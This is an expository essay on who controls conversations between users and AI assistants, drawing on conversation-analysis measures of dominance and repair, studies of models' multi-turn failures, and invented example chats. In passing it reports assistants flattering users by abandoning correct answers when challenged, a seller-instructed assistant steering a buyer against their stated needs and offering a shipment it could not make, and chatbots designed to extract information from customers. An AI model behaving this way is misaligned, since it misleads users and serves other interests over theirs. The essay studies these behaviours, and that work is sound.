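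Linell and colleagues used the term interactional dominance for setting the direction of a conversation. The dominant party directs what the other says and does, and avoids being directed in return. Itakura and Tsui call their version sequential dominance, which means controlling the direction of a conversation by making moves that the other party complies with. Linell and colleagues also distinguished topical dominance, which means introducing the topics of conversation.

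Linell and colleagues measured interactional dominance by scoring each turn from 1 to 6. A minimal response that starts nothing new gets the lowest score, and a turn that ignores what came before and demands a response gets the highest. Length doesn't affect the score, so a turn of 300 words counts no more than a turn of three. The difference between two people's median scores shows how one-sided their conversation is. *The paradox of helping* (Gillespie and Hald, 2017) reports that Linell and colleagues found a difference of 0.07 for friends chatting and 1.97 for a court trial.

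Gillespie and Hald used this scale because word counts would have been misleading, since people who find speaking difficult will say less even when nobody dominates them. They filmed 20 people with aphasia, a language impairment that can follow a stroke or brain injury, as each planned a meal with a partner or close relative. The relatives said 412 words on average and the people with aphasia 156. The scores showed that the relatives also steered the conversation. Their median score was 1.5 points higher, and 39% of their turns demanded a response, compared with 3% of the turns by people with aphasia. In one case, a person with aphasia quickly and clearly answered "Alex" when the question was whom to invite, but the relative ignored this and asked who they would invite.

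Strangers who talk more in a conversation also tend to steer it more. *Subclinical Primary Psychopathy, but Not Physical Formidability or Attractiveness, Predicts Conversational Dominance* measured both in 105 people. A person's share of the words correlated at 0.57 with the share of sequences they started, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Starting sequences had almost no correlation with interrupting (0.06).

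This correlation doesn't show that long turns give people control, because something else may produce both. *Content Domain and Language Competence in Computer-mediated Conversation for Learning* (Leone, 2012) describes recorded video calls between an English and an Italian student who were learning each other's languages. When they discussed rugby, which the English student played, she took longer turns and introduced more topics than her partner, even though they were speaking Italian. Her knowledge of the game probably explains both. Assistants often know more than their users about the subject of a chat, so their knowledge could likewise explain both the length of their answers and any control they have over the conversation.

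### Only moves that succeed count

Itakura and Tsui objected to earlier research that treated every question or interruption as a sign of dominance. They counted initiations, which are moves that call for a response, such as a question, a request or a statement that invites comment. An initiation is successful control only if the other person gives the kind of response it calls for. If that person challenges it or starts something else, it is only an attempt at control.

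In one recording, a student tells a woman about a boy he tutors in English. He says the boy doesn't understand "we", and she repeats this in agreement, so his move succeeds. She then suggests that perhaps the boy knows only "My name is". The student replies that the boy doesn't know that either, so her move fails.

Itakura and Tsui recorded eight male-female pairs of first-year university students in Japan talking for about ten minutes on familiar topics, and analysed about 100 turns from each pair. The men succeeded with 154 of their 211 initiations (73%) and the women with 131 of 185 (71%). The difference was significant in only one pair, where the woman succeeded with 20 of 23 and the man with 14 of 24. One such result among eight pairs could easily be due to chance. Men dominated two pairs in the number of interruptions, and a woman dominated one.

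The researchers then read three of the conversations closely and concluded that the man had dominated all of them. The woman with 20 successes had used many of them to keep the tutor talking about his pupil. She asked how he had found the job and sympathised with him. When she said she doubted she could teach, he didn't contradict her.

In another pair, neither speaker clearly dominated by number of initiations, but the man had lived abroad and spoke as an expert on learning English. When the woman tried to describe her own class, he said he didn't know what other classes were like, and later said only "Oh really". He became talkative again once she returned to his subject. In the third pair, the woman succeeded in eight of her 11 attempts to take over a turn, but used five of these to show interest in the man's stories.

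This conclusion rests on the researchers' reading of three conversations, which others might interpret differently. But it does show a weakness in the counts, which don't distinguish a question that encourages someone to continue with their own subject from one that moves them to a new subject. If an assistant asks, "Shall I explain that step again?" and later, "Would you like a chart?", a yes to either counts as one success.

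Measuring control by success rate can also make a long reply look less controlling than a short one. In the egg conversation, the user's one initiation, the question, succeeded. If we count each topic the assistant volunteered as an initiation, it made five (egg size, altitude, ice baths, peeling and the chart), and the user took up only the chart. The assistant's success rate would then be 20%, compared with 100% without the extra two hundred words.

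### Who controls an interview?

In a news interview, a politician may do most of the talking while the journalist chooses the subjects and decides when to move on. Itakura and Tsui quote Harvey Sacks, who explained that the questioner seems to have the first right to do something with the answers, such as draw a conclusion. As long as questioners keep asking, he said, "in part they have control of the conversation".

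Researchers have applied the same idea to their own interviews. *Comparing Skype (video calling) and in-person qualitative interview modes* cites Steinar Kvale's view that asking someone questions is itself a sign of domination. To measure how far the interviewer dominated, the study counted only the words the interviewer used to steer the exchange or to summarise and assess what the participant had said, leaving out small encouragements such as "go on".

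A medical consultation can work the same way, with a patient describing symptoms at length in answer to a doctor's short questions. The patient also can't easily reverse the roles. Leone points out that a patient whose doctor asks "how are you?" does not answer, "Fine, thank you and how are you?" She calls this fixed inequality "asymmetry" and uses "dominance" for an imbalance that the participants could reverse.

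By the interviewer's standard, a user who asks ten questions and gets ten 400-word answers controls the conversation, because the user chose all ten subjects and was free to change the subject at any time. The assistant's large share of the talking is no more a sign of control, by this standard, than a politician's long answers in an interview.

But a journalist usually arrives with a list of questions, and someone seeking advice may not know what to ask next. Their second question often depends on the first answer. In *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, Whittaker and Stenton studied four phone calls in which clients sought help with software, and found that control can pass to the expert in such conversations. In each call, the client began every topic in the first part and the expert began the later ones. In 19 of the 21 topics, the person who began the topic also controlled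 more of its turns.

### How the last sentence decides

Whittaker and Stenton located control by sorting utterances into four types:

- **Questions:** the speaker has control, unless the question directly follows the other person's question or command. In that case it is probably an attempt to clarify what the other person said.
- **Assertions:** the speaker has control, unless the assertion answers a question.
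- **Commands:** the speaker has control. Advice such as "What I would do if I were you is to relink X" counts as a command.
- **Prompts:** the listener has control. These are utterances such as "Yes" or "Uhu" that have no content of their own and let the other person continue.

If a turn contains several utterances, the rules apply only to the last one. In the 450 turns of the four calls, control stayed with one person for about eight turns at a time. Control shifted 56 times. In 36 of those cases, the person in control had first used a prompt, a repetition or a summary to signal that they had nothing to add. The other 20 shifts were interruptions, which rarely led to a new topic.

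We can apply these rules to an assistant by changing only the last sentence of the long reply about the egg. The table also gives the result under Itakura and Tsui's rule, which depends on what the user does next.

| Last sentence of the reply | Control under Whittaker and Stenton's rules | Control under Itakura and Tsui's rule |
|---|---|---|
| "It takes a little longer at high altitude." | User | User, whose question got an answer |
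| "Would you like a chart of boiling times?" | Assistant | Assistant, if the user accepts |
| "Is your egg straight from the fridge?" | User | Assistant, if the user answers |

Under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, the plain stop leaves the user in control because the last sentence is part of an answer. The closing offer gives control to the assistant because it is a question about something new. The clarifying question leaves control with the user because the user's question prompted it. None of these results would change if the assistant had written only "Six minutes" before each ending.

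They would also be the same for a 2,000-word reply, because the rules depend only on the last sentence. This makes sense on the phone, where people usually respond to what they have just heard. A chat user can respond to any part of a reply, so we can't use the rules to tell whether the earlier parts had an effect.

The rules also leave some endings unclear. The sentence about altitude comes long after the answer to the user's question, so it arguably no longer answers anything. The assistant would then have control, and length would matter after all, because a reply that keeps adding information is more likely to end on something the user didn't ask about. If the last sentence were "Peel it under cold running water", it would be a command, which also gives the assistant control. A user who types only "thanks" has apparently produced a prompt and handed control to the assistant, although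 most people would say the user was trying to end the conversation.

### Closing offers and suggested questions

If the ending matters so much, so does the frequency of closing offers, which developers can change. According to TechRound's *chatgpt has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in mid-March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". OpenAI evidently considered these phrases a fault, but the update doesn't show how often users had followed them up.

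Complaints continued after the update. In *Serious Report*, a user of OpenAI's community forum objected that a large share of GPT-5.6's replies ended with two or three suggested next steps. One complaint can't show how common such endings were.

A company that uses a model can also ask it to propose next steps. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) compared a general assistant with one instructed to act as a seller in five shopping scenarios with invented products. The general assistant proposed a concrete next step, such as starting a trial or getting a quote, in two scenarios, and the seller did in all five. With so few scenarios, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.25).

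The scenarios show how an offer can work against the user's stated needs. In one about an office, the buyer's main concern was six months of uncertainty. The general assistant explained the trade-off without making a clear choice, while the seller recommended a 24-month term and offered to lock it in. In another, the seller offered to ship a cable although it had no way to do so.

Some products put their suggestions on buttons. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on suggested questions in online shopping, includes a prompt that has a model write three follow-ups the user can click. If the user's aim is clear but broad, the suggestions should narrow it with questions about details or next steps. If the aim is already specific, they should broaden it with related or alternative questions. The model has to write them from the user's point of view.

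These buttons create a problem for both ways of locating control. Software generates the questions and chooses which three to show together, but once a user clicks one, the transcript shows the user asking it and the assistant answering, so the user appears to be in control. An analyst would need to know which messages the user typed and which they only clicked.

Records of real conversations give little evidence of whether users follow an assistant's suggestions. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which a user asked an assistant for purchase advice. In 49 of them, the user sent no further message about the purchase. In the other 18, only one user rejected an option the assistant had provided. The rest didn't necessarily accept one, and the records can't show what they would have bought without the advice.

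### What a long reply could add

Even if the last sentence of a long reply matters most, the rest could also affect what the user does next by introducing subtopics, framing the problem in a certain way, or listing options. The evidence for each of these is different.

There is some evidence that users take up subtopics from long replies. In Sayres and colleagues' second health study, some people ignored the assistant's questions and asked about something it had mentioned. One woman asked for treatment recommendations for perimenopause, the years around the end of menstruation, and then about the risks and benefits of hormone replacement therapy. But the researchers' summary of her health questions also mentions this therapy, so she may have already had it in mind. Others asked about something different, such as a man who asked about the best diet for healthy hair and then whether lack of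 sleep causes vitamin deficiencies. The study did not test whether shorter answers would have led to different questions.

Researchers can measure topical dominance by counting the new content words a speaker introduces, so a longer reply will nearly always score higher. But a subtopic steers the conversation only if someone takes it up. The man who had lived abroad ended his partner's attempts to discuss her class by showing no interest in them, and a user can likewise ignore an assistant's four paragraphs on altitude and peeling.

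Framing a problem means describing it so that some solutions seem relevant and others don't. If a user asks how to get a flatmate to wash up, the assistant might treat this as a failure to communicate, an unfair division of work or a reason to move out. Itakura and Tsui's recordings contain a human example. The woman who had failed to interest her partner in her class also said she would like to study in Australia. He said more than once that graduating there was hard, and described how desperately the Japanese students he knew worked before exams. She later said there would be "absolutely no hope" for her, and he agreed.

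He made this case over several turns, and saying more may have strengthened it. But she had belittled her own English earlier and might have given up anyway. A short reply can also frame a problem. "Draw up a rota" presents the washing-up as a matter of organisation in four words. The recordings therefore show that framing can discourage someone, but not how much the length contributed.

The evidence on menus comes from the families Gillespie and Hald studied, in which relatives suggested answers to the planning questions 147 times. About 70% of these suggestions worked. Most of the successful ones contained a single option, such as "chicken?", which the person with aphasia could accept or reject with one word. When a suggestion contained two or more options, the person often just said "yes", and the relative had to go through them again one at a time. The help was meant to supply ideas that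 the person might not have produced alone, but it also directed the conversation.

People without a language impairment can more easily say that they want none of the options, so this result may not apply to most users of assistants. A short menu may also steer the conversation more than a long one, since "Fish or chicken?" leaves out far more dishes than a list of twenty does.

### Handing over the turn and keeping the direction

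The two methods give different results for the clarifying question because they define control differently. Whittaker and Stenton consider what prompted the question. In the example of the message to Sam, the user's request prompted the assistant to ask whether Sam was a friend or a manager. Itakura and Tsui consider how the question affects the next turn. It calls for the user to say who Sam is, and if they do, the assistant's move has succeeded. The user still controls the purpose of the conversation, while the assistant controls its next step.

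Sayres and colleagues' comparison with 130 people shows how much an assistant's questions can change what users do. In the conversations that participants shared, the ordinary assistant asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, while the version designed to ask questions included a clarifying question in 88%. Users of the questioning version responded far more often with the information it had requested, such as a description of a rash. Users of the ordinary assistant were more likely to take the initiative by asking for more detail, changing the topic or ending the conversation early. Participants still found the questioning version more helpful.

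Conversations about the cause of symptoms lasted about 5.0 turns on average with the questioning version, compared with 3.3 with the ordinary assistant. Conversations about other health questions did not reliably differ in length. This fits the idea that people accept direction, as they do from a doctor, when they don't know which facts matter. The versions' different layouts may also have contributed to the difference.

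An assistant can use the same form of question for someone else's benefit. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) describes customer-service chatbots that try to get information the company wants. At each turn, the model decides whether to just answer the user or also ask a question. If it asks, its instructions are to answer first, then write one sentence that refers back to the answer, gives a reason for the question and leads naturally into it, and then ask the question.

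This looks like an ordinary clarifying question to the user, and a strict reading of Whittaker and Stenton's rules might leave the user in control, but the company chose what to find out before the user had written anything. The assistant could have helped the customer without that information, whereas it needs to know who Sam is to write the message.

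## Correcting a mistake inside a long answer

An assistant can also send a conversation in the wrong direction by misreading the request. The user then has to get the assistant to correct itself. In spoken conversation, people deal with most problems within a sentence or two of where they arise.

### How people divide the work of repair

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks found in their 1977 paper that a repair can start in four places:

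1. The speaker starts it during the turn. One man begins to say "the ma-" and changes it to "the husband".
2. The speaker starts it just after the turn could have ended, as in "We're just working on a different thing, the same thing."
3. The listener starts it in the next turn, for instance by asking "Who?"
4. The original speaker starts it in the third turn, after the listener has responded. Hannah says that a man is going to make his own paintings, Bea murmurs "Mm hm", and Hannah says she means his own frames.

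The speaker gets the first two chances to make a repair, and most repairs happen then. A listener who starts a repair usually points to the problem and leaves the speaker to fix it. When Ken calls a waitress a waiter, Al asks only "Waiter?", and Ken corrects himself and apologises. Al evidently knew the right word, because he then says, "That's better." Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning that the way conversation is organised favours it, whatever the people involved want.

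Listeners also tend to wait until the turn is over before they question a mistake. In one recording, three children are playing water tag and Steven has to count to ten. He counts "six, eleven, eight", and Susan lets him reach ten before she asks, "Eleven?" He repeats the mistake and says "seven" only after Nancy asks the same question.

The ordinary rules of turn-taking don't fully explain why listeners wait before raising a problem. People starting an ordinary turn often overlap the end of the previous one slightly, but people starting a repair rarely do, and they often leave a short silence first. Schegloff and colleagues conclude that listeners are giving the speaker another chance to fix the problem. Many listeners never mention a mistake, since anyone who understands a turn well enough to correct it can usually carry on with the conversation.

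In early research on conversation, nearly all the repairs studied began within three turns, counting the one that contained the problem. Researchers later found that listeners sometimes start a repair after the next turn has passed, as the review article *Repair* notes.

The system is much the same in other languages. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, including Lao, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. Listeners started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language they had three main ways to start one: an open question ("Huh?"), a question about one part of the turn ("Who?"), or a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific one they could, which saved the speaker from repeating everything. Together,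 the listener's request and the speaker's solution were only about as long as the turn they repaired.

In these conversations, listeners used an open question such as "Huh?" in an estimated 39% of repairs under ordinary conditions. The figure fell to 31% after relatively long turns, and to 16% when other talk came between the problem and the repair. "Huh?" normally refers to whatever the speaker has just said, so a listener has to say more to identify a problem further back.

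### Twelve claims and one chance to object

A listener waits only a second or two for a one-sentence turn to end, and then has one claim to object to. When an assistant writes a reply with twelve claims, the user gets one chance to object to all twelve, and it comes after the assistant has already built later claims on earlier ones.

Suppose a user types, "I need a roast chicken dinner for six. What do I do, and when?" The user is cooking for two people and wants to eat at six o'clock. The assistant thinks there are six people and makes these claims:

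| Claim | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Roast chicken goes well with potatoes and carrots. | |
| 2. You are feeding six people. | The misreading |
| 3. You need two chickens. | Claim 2 |
| 4. You need two kilos of potatoes. | Claim 2 |
| 5. You need a kilo of carrots. | Claim 2 |
| 6. The chickens will fill the oven. | Claim 3 |
| 7. The potatoes have to go in after the chickens come out. | Claim 6 |
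| 8. The cooking will take two and a half hours. | Claim 7 |
| 9. Start at five to eat at half past seven. | Claim 8 |
| 10. Let the meat rest before you carve it. | |
| 11. Make the gravy while it rests. | |
| 12. Keep the bones for stock. | |

If a friend in the kitchen had said, "So there'll be six of you," the user would have replied, "No, six o'clock," and the friend would never have mentioned a second chicken. In the chat, seven more claims depend on the misreading before the user replies. To repair it, the user has to:

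1. Notice that something is wrong. The second chicken or the late dinner may attract attention before claim 2 does.
2. Trace the problem back to claim 2. If the user only writes, "I've got one chicken," the assistant may try to divide it among six people.
3. Tell the assistant which claim is wrong and what the request meant.
4. Work out that claims 3 to 9 are now unreliable and the others still hold, or trust the assistant to do this.
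5. Read the new reply and check it. The assistant might shorten the shopping list but still allow two and a half hours for cooking.

Longer replies give an assistant more opportunities to make a mistake. If each claim independently had a hypothetical 5% chance of being wrong, a reply with twelve claims would have about a 46% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^12).

But length can also help the user spot a misreading. The user can notice the mistake here because the answer mentions a second chicken, but might have suspected nothing if the assistant had written only "Start at five". And if the assistant has understood the request, one message with twelve claims is much less trouble for the user than having to acknowledge twelve separate messages.

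### How models respond to a challenge

Even a user who finds the mistake needs the assistant to respond sensibly. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this with 5,111 maths problems, 2,600 of which had no valid answer. In one of these, Faye arranges her crayons in 16 rows of −6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated that she had −96 crayons.

Five models answered every problem. The researchers then challenged each answer in three ways, from "Are you sure?" to "Shouldn't it be 36?", which produced 76,665 further replies. They counted a reply to an unanswerable problem as right if the model declined to give a number. The ranges in the table cover the three challenges.

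| Model | Right at first, answerable | Right at first, unanswerable | Right answers kept, answerable | Wrong answers kept, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | 73–77% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | 77–92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 43–48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 44–51% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | About 40% after the first two challenges |

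When challenged, GPT-4o kept most of its answers, right or wrong. Out of every 100 unanswerable problems, it got about 59 wrong at first. It stood by about 44 of those wrong answers and 36 of its 41 right ones. A user who took its persistence as a sign that it was right would have been misled more than half the time.

The DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, had the opposite problem. It initially got 95 of every 100 answerable problems right. When asked "Are you sure?", it abandoned about 41 of those right answers and corrected about three of the five wrong ones. Real users would get better results if they mostly challenged answers that looked wrong. An appendix to the paper lists DeepSeek's and Mistral's accuracy on answerable problems after the challenges as 37% and 40%. These numbers are too low to fit the other figures, so the exact size of the two models' decline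 is uncertain.

The researchers always suggested 36 because it was never the right answer to an answerable problem. Four of the five models were more likely to answer 36 after the suggestion, but GPT-4o was not. Claude answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable problems, although it almost never abandoned a right answer to an answerable one.

The models mentioned the underlying problem in an estimated 42% to 70% of their wrong answers to unanswerable questions, but gave a number anyway. A user who looked only at the final number would have missed this warning. The estimate comes from a simple classifier that was right about 75% of the time.

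Lachenmaier and colleagues did not vary the length of the replies, and each reply had only one final answer to dispute, so the study shows that these models respond unreliably to repair but not that long answers cause the problem. Correcting a plan like the one for the chicken dinner might also take more than challenging a single number.

### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

A correction doesn't erase what the assistant has already written. Pütz and Esposito (2024) explain in *Performance without understanding* that each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the text of the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. After the user writes, "I meant six o'clock," this text still refers to two chickens and dinner at half past seven.

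In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models perform when users reveal what they want a little at a time. They took 600 tasks, such as writing programs, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into several messages. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and supplies the details later.

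Suppose a model is told everything except that the snowballs melt, and it answers that Jay needs three hours to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour. When the user mentions the melting, the model has to discard that answer. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The researchers ran each task ten times with each of 15 models, while another model played the user, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting the tasks lowered scores by 39% on average. When the models received the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, they scored about 95% as well as with the original wording, so the rewording can't explain most of the drop.

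The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Laban and colleagues measured a model's ability on a task by its 90th-percentile score, and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to a gap of about 50 points out of 100 between good and bad runs of the same task.

Early assumptions seem to be part of the reason. On programming and maths tasks, models scored 31 on average when they first tried to give a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. Answers also tended to grow as the models revised them, ending up 20% to 300% longer than answers to the undivided tasks. Even programs that worked were 27% longer, which suggests that the models had kept parts of earlier attempts they no longer needed.

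Laban and colleagues also compared runs of the same model on the same task by average reply length. Runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and those with the longest scored 35.6. Shorter replies did better on five of the six kinds of task but worse on the sixth, which required the model to issue commands to other software. The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which then confuse the model. But failure could also have raised the average length. In most tasks, the conversation ended once the model answered correctly, so unsuccessful runs included more of the later, longer attempts.

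The simulated user supplied missing details but was not designed to tell the model that it had misunderstood. The experiment therefore shows how badly models revise their own assumptions, not how they respond to an explicit correction. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability.

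Newer models still have the problem, though some have it less severely. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 627 of these tasks, both whole and split. Splitting lowered the average score by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, also newer than GPT-4o, lost 21.1 and 22.4 points.

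To test whether the assistant's own replies caused its failures, Li and colleagues replayed the user's messages from finished conversations but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved commands to other software but fell by 13 points on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code that the model could build on.

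In 264 of these conversations, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the reply it replaced. Scores rose by 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones. The content of the earlier replies therefore affected the outcome, but their length alone had no measurable effect. Long replies could still do harm by containing more wrong assumptions, but this experiment didn't test that.

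### Who does the repairing

Pütz and Esposito argue that chatbots depend on people to find and fix misunderstandings. They told GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." A person might have asked which object broke, but the model assumed it was the violin and offered sympathy.

They then tried several corrections, and only the one that stated both the mistake and the right answer fully worked. When the user wrote that the bottle had broken, not the violin, the model apologised and described the accident correctly. When the user wrote only that "the other thing" had broken and left pieces of glass, the model apologised but now said that someone had dropped the bottle. When the user mentioned the glass without pointing out an error, the model gave advice about broken glass and never acknowledged its mistake.

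In another conversation, the model wrongly claimed that 9,791 was not prime, giving 97 × 101 = 9,797 as the reason. When the user asked whether it was sure, it apologised and changed its answer. When the user asked again, it went back to the wrong answer and the same irrelevant multiplication. Pütz and Esposito conclude that the model followed what the user's questions implied without understanding them.

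When people talk to each other, a listener can often start a repair by just saying "Huh?" or "Waiter?" and rely on the speaker to see the problem. In these conversations with a model from 2023, users had to know the answer already, or at least suspect that the model was wrong. These few examples show that the user may have to find the mistake, though they can't establish what later models understand.

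### Quoting, editing and starting again

In a written conversation, unlike a spoken one, users can scroll back and quote the exact claim that is wrong, however long the reply is. The user with the chicken could copy claim 2 and write, "I meant six o'clock. There are two of us."

In many chat products, users can also edit their own messages. Pütz and Esposito used this feature to try different corrections from the same point in the violin conversation. The user with the chicken could change the original request to "for two people, to eat at six o'clock" and send it again. The assistant would then write a new reply without seeing the earlier misunderstanding, whereas a listener in a spoken conversation would still remember what the speaker first said.

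Regenerating a reply, which means asking for another reply to the same message, takes even less effort. It makes most sense when the mistake happened by chance, and the large differences between runs in Laban and colleagues' experiment suggest that many mistakes do. It is less likely to help when the request is unclear, since another reply to "for six" may also assume six people.

Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. In their tests, GPT-4o scored 59 on the split tasks. It scored 77 when the user repeated all the details at the end of the same conversation, and 91 when it received them as a list in a new conversation.

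Replacing a single earlier reply can sometimes improve the final answer. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the assistant had done worse than when given the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged". In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer. Some improvements may have been luck, because the researchers made about six attempts per conversation. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

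Users would also have trouble knowing which reply to remove. Replacing a reply usually made no difference, and a reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect.

*Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people on the discussion site often started repairs that remained incomplete, even though they could quote and reread one another's posts. An assistant will at least reply to a correction, whereas someone on Reddit may have stopped reading.

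People who talk to an assistant can't quote a sentence or edit a request they have already spoken. In *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 people talk to ChatGPT through an Amazon Alexa speaker. Participants had to say "Alexa" before they could interrupt an answer. The researchers list oversharing among the system's limitations and recommend organising spoken answers in a hierarchy. For the chicken dinner, a voice assistant could first ask "So you're feeding six people?" and give the shopping list after the user replies.

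## Measuring how much control a user has

Conversational agency is a user's ability to decide where a conversation goes, how long it lasts, what gets corrected and when it ends. No single number covers all of this, but researchers have found ways to measure parts of it, mostly in conversations between people. These measures can give opposite results for the same chat.

### Two versions of one task

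Suppose a user has tomato plants in pots and wants to spend almost nothing on watering them. In both versions of the conversation, the user first asks, "How do I keep my tomato plants alive for two weeks while I'm away?"

In the long version, the assistant replies with 310 words describing six ways to water a vegetable bed, including one that uses upturned plastic bottles. The user writes, "They're in pots, not the ground. Which is cheapest?" The assistant accepts the correction, drops two methods that work only in beds, and compares the cost of the rest in 220 words, concluding that bottles are the cheapest. The user asks, "How do I make the bottle one?" The assistant explains in 140 words and ends by saying two bottles per pot should be enough.

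In the short version, the assistant recommends a watering timer and asks whether the user has an outdoor tap (30 words). The user answers, "Yes, by the back door. But the plants are in pots, and I'd rather not spend much." The assistant says a timer can water pots through thin tubes and offers to compare three timers (50 words). The user replies, "OK, if they're cheap." The assistant describes three timers with their prices and asks which the user prefers (70 words).

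The user writes, "None of them. When I said I'd rather not spend much, I meant nearly nothing. Is there a way to do it with things I already have at home, like old bottles?" The assistant apologises, recommends the cheapest timer, and offers to list the parts (40 words). The user gives in with "Fine, go ahead", and the assistant lists them (20 words).

The user writes 30 words in the long version and the assistant writes 670. In the short version, they write 70 and 210.

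| Measure | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's talk share | 96% | 75% |
| Developed topics that the user introduced | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| User's direction-setting moves that succeeded | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Assistant's direction-setting moves that succeeded | None made | 3 of 4 |
| Messages after which the user held control | 6 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| User's repairs that succeeded | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
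| Closing offers the user accepted | None made | 2 of 2 |
| Control the user reports | Not in the transcript | Not in the transcript |

The user had less control in the long version as measured by talk share, but more as measured by topics, moves, turns and repairs. The user also got a nearly free solution in that version. Because the example is invented, it shows only that the measures can disagree, not how often they do.

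### Talk share

Talk share, defined here as the assistant's percentage of the words in a conversation, is easy to calculate but means little without a comparison.

*Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (Völkel, Buschek and colleagues, 2021) provides one reference point. In an online survey, 205 people wrote both sides of conversations with a perfect voice assistant in everyday situations, such as finding film times or choosing music. Across the 1,835 dialogues, the assistant spoke about 24 words on average and the user about 21, giving the assistant a talk share of 54%. In dialogues about turning off the lights at bedtime, the assistant spoke slightly less than the user.

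The participants still wanted the assistant to take some initiative. In at least one of their dialogues, 83% had the assistant propose a next step that nobody had asked for, such as booking the cinema tickets, and 80% had the user hand over the lead at some point. The user started 92% of the dialogues, but the assistant had the last word in 67%. The assistant could therefore do a good deal of steering even though it and the user talked almost equally. Because the dialogues were imaginary and mostly about small household tasks, the 54% talk share is not a target for someone who wants an essay or a program.

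Research on conversations between people shows another weakness of talk share. *Time is On My Side* (Zhang, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) analysed 1,594 video calls between pairs of strangers, who talked for about 25 minutes and then rated how much they had enjoyed it. It measured imbalance as the more talkative person's share of the talking time. In the most balanced quarter of calls, 31.8% of speakers gave the highest possible rating, compared with 25.3% in the least balanced quarter. The quieter person was less likely to give that rating when the call was more unequal.

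The researchers then measured the share of speaking time again in overlapping windows of two and a half minutes. This separated calls in which the speakers took turns dominating from calls in which they went back and forth quickly. Over the whole call, the more talkative person spoke 53% of the time when speakers took turns dominating and 54% in quick exchanges. But speakers enjoyed the calls with turns more, rating them 7.79 out of 9 on average, against 7.26 for quick exchanges. Quick exchanges were about as enjoyable as calls that one person dominated throughout.

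A long turn can be welcome if the other person gets one later. In chats with assistants, though, the assistant takes nearly all the long turns. Zhang and colleagues caution that their method doesn't accurately model who has control or who has the floor.

### Topics, moves and turns

To measure whose topics get developed, a coder lists every topic that both parties write about and notes who introduced it:

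user's topic share = developed topics the user introduced ÷ all developed topics

In both versions of the tomato conversation, the user introduced three developed topics: watering, pots and cost. The assistant introduced one in the long version (the bottles) and three in the short version (the tap, the timers and the extra parts). The user's question about old bottles doesn't count in the short version because the assistant never responded to it.

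This measure gives the outdoor tap as much weight as the timers, although the timers became the main topic of the conversation. It also depends on where the coder thinks one topic ends and another begins. Whittaker and Stenton asked five judges whether each of 56 changes of control also changed the topic, and all five agreed in only 24 cases.

The success rate of direction-setting moves follows Itakura and Tsui's rule:

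success rate = moves the other party complied with ÷ moves made

The user's three moves in the short version were the opening question, the request to keep the cost down, and the question about things at home. The user got what they asked for only with the opening question. The assistant's one failure was asking which timer the user preferred.

Checking only the next reply can overstate a user's success, because an assistant may follow an instruction at first and later stop. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following users' constraints in long conversations. Even with a single constraint, accuracy fell as the conversation grew, in some cases by more than 11%. It fell by more than 9% when users added or replaced constraints. A coder should therefore check an instruction such as "no bullet points" against every later reply.

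The third measure in this group applies Whittaker and Stenton's control rules to the last sentence of each message:

user's control share = messages after which the user holds control ÷ all messages

In the long version, every assistant reply ends with part of an answer, so the user keeps control. In the short version, the user has control for the first three messages, because the question about the tap only clarifies the request. The offer to compare timers gives control to the assistant, and the user regains it for one message by asking about old bottles.

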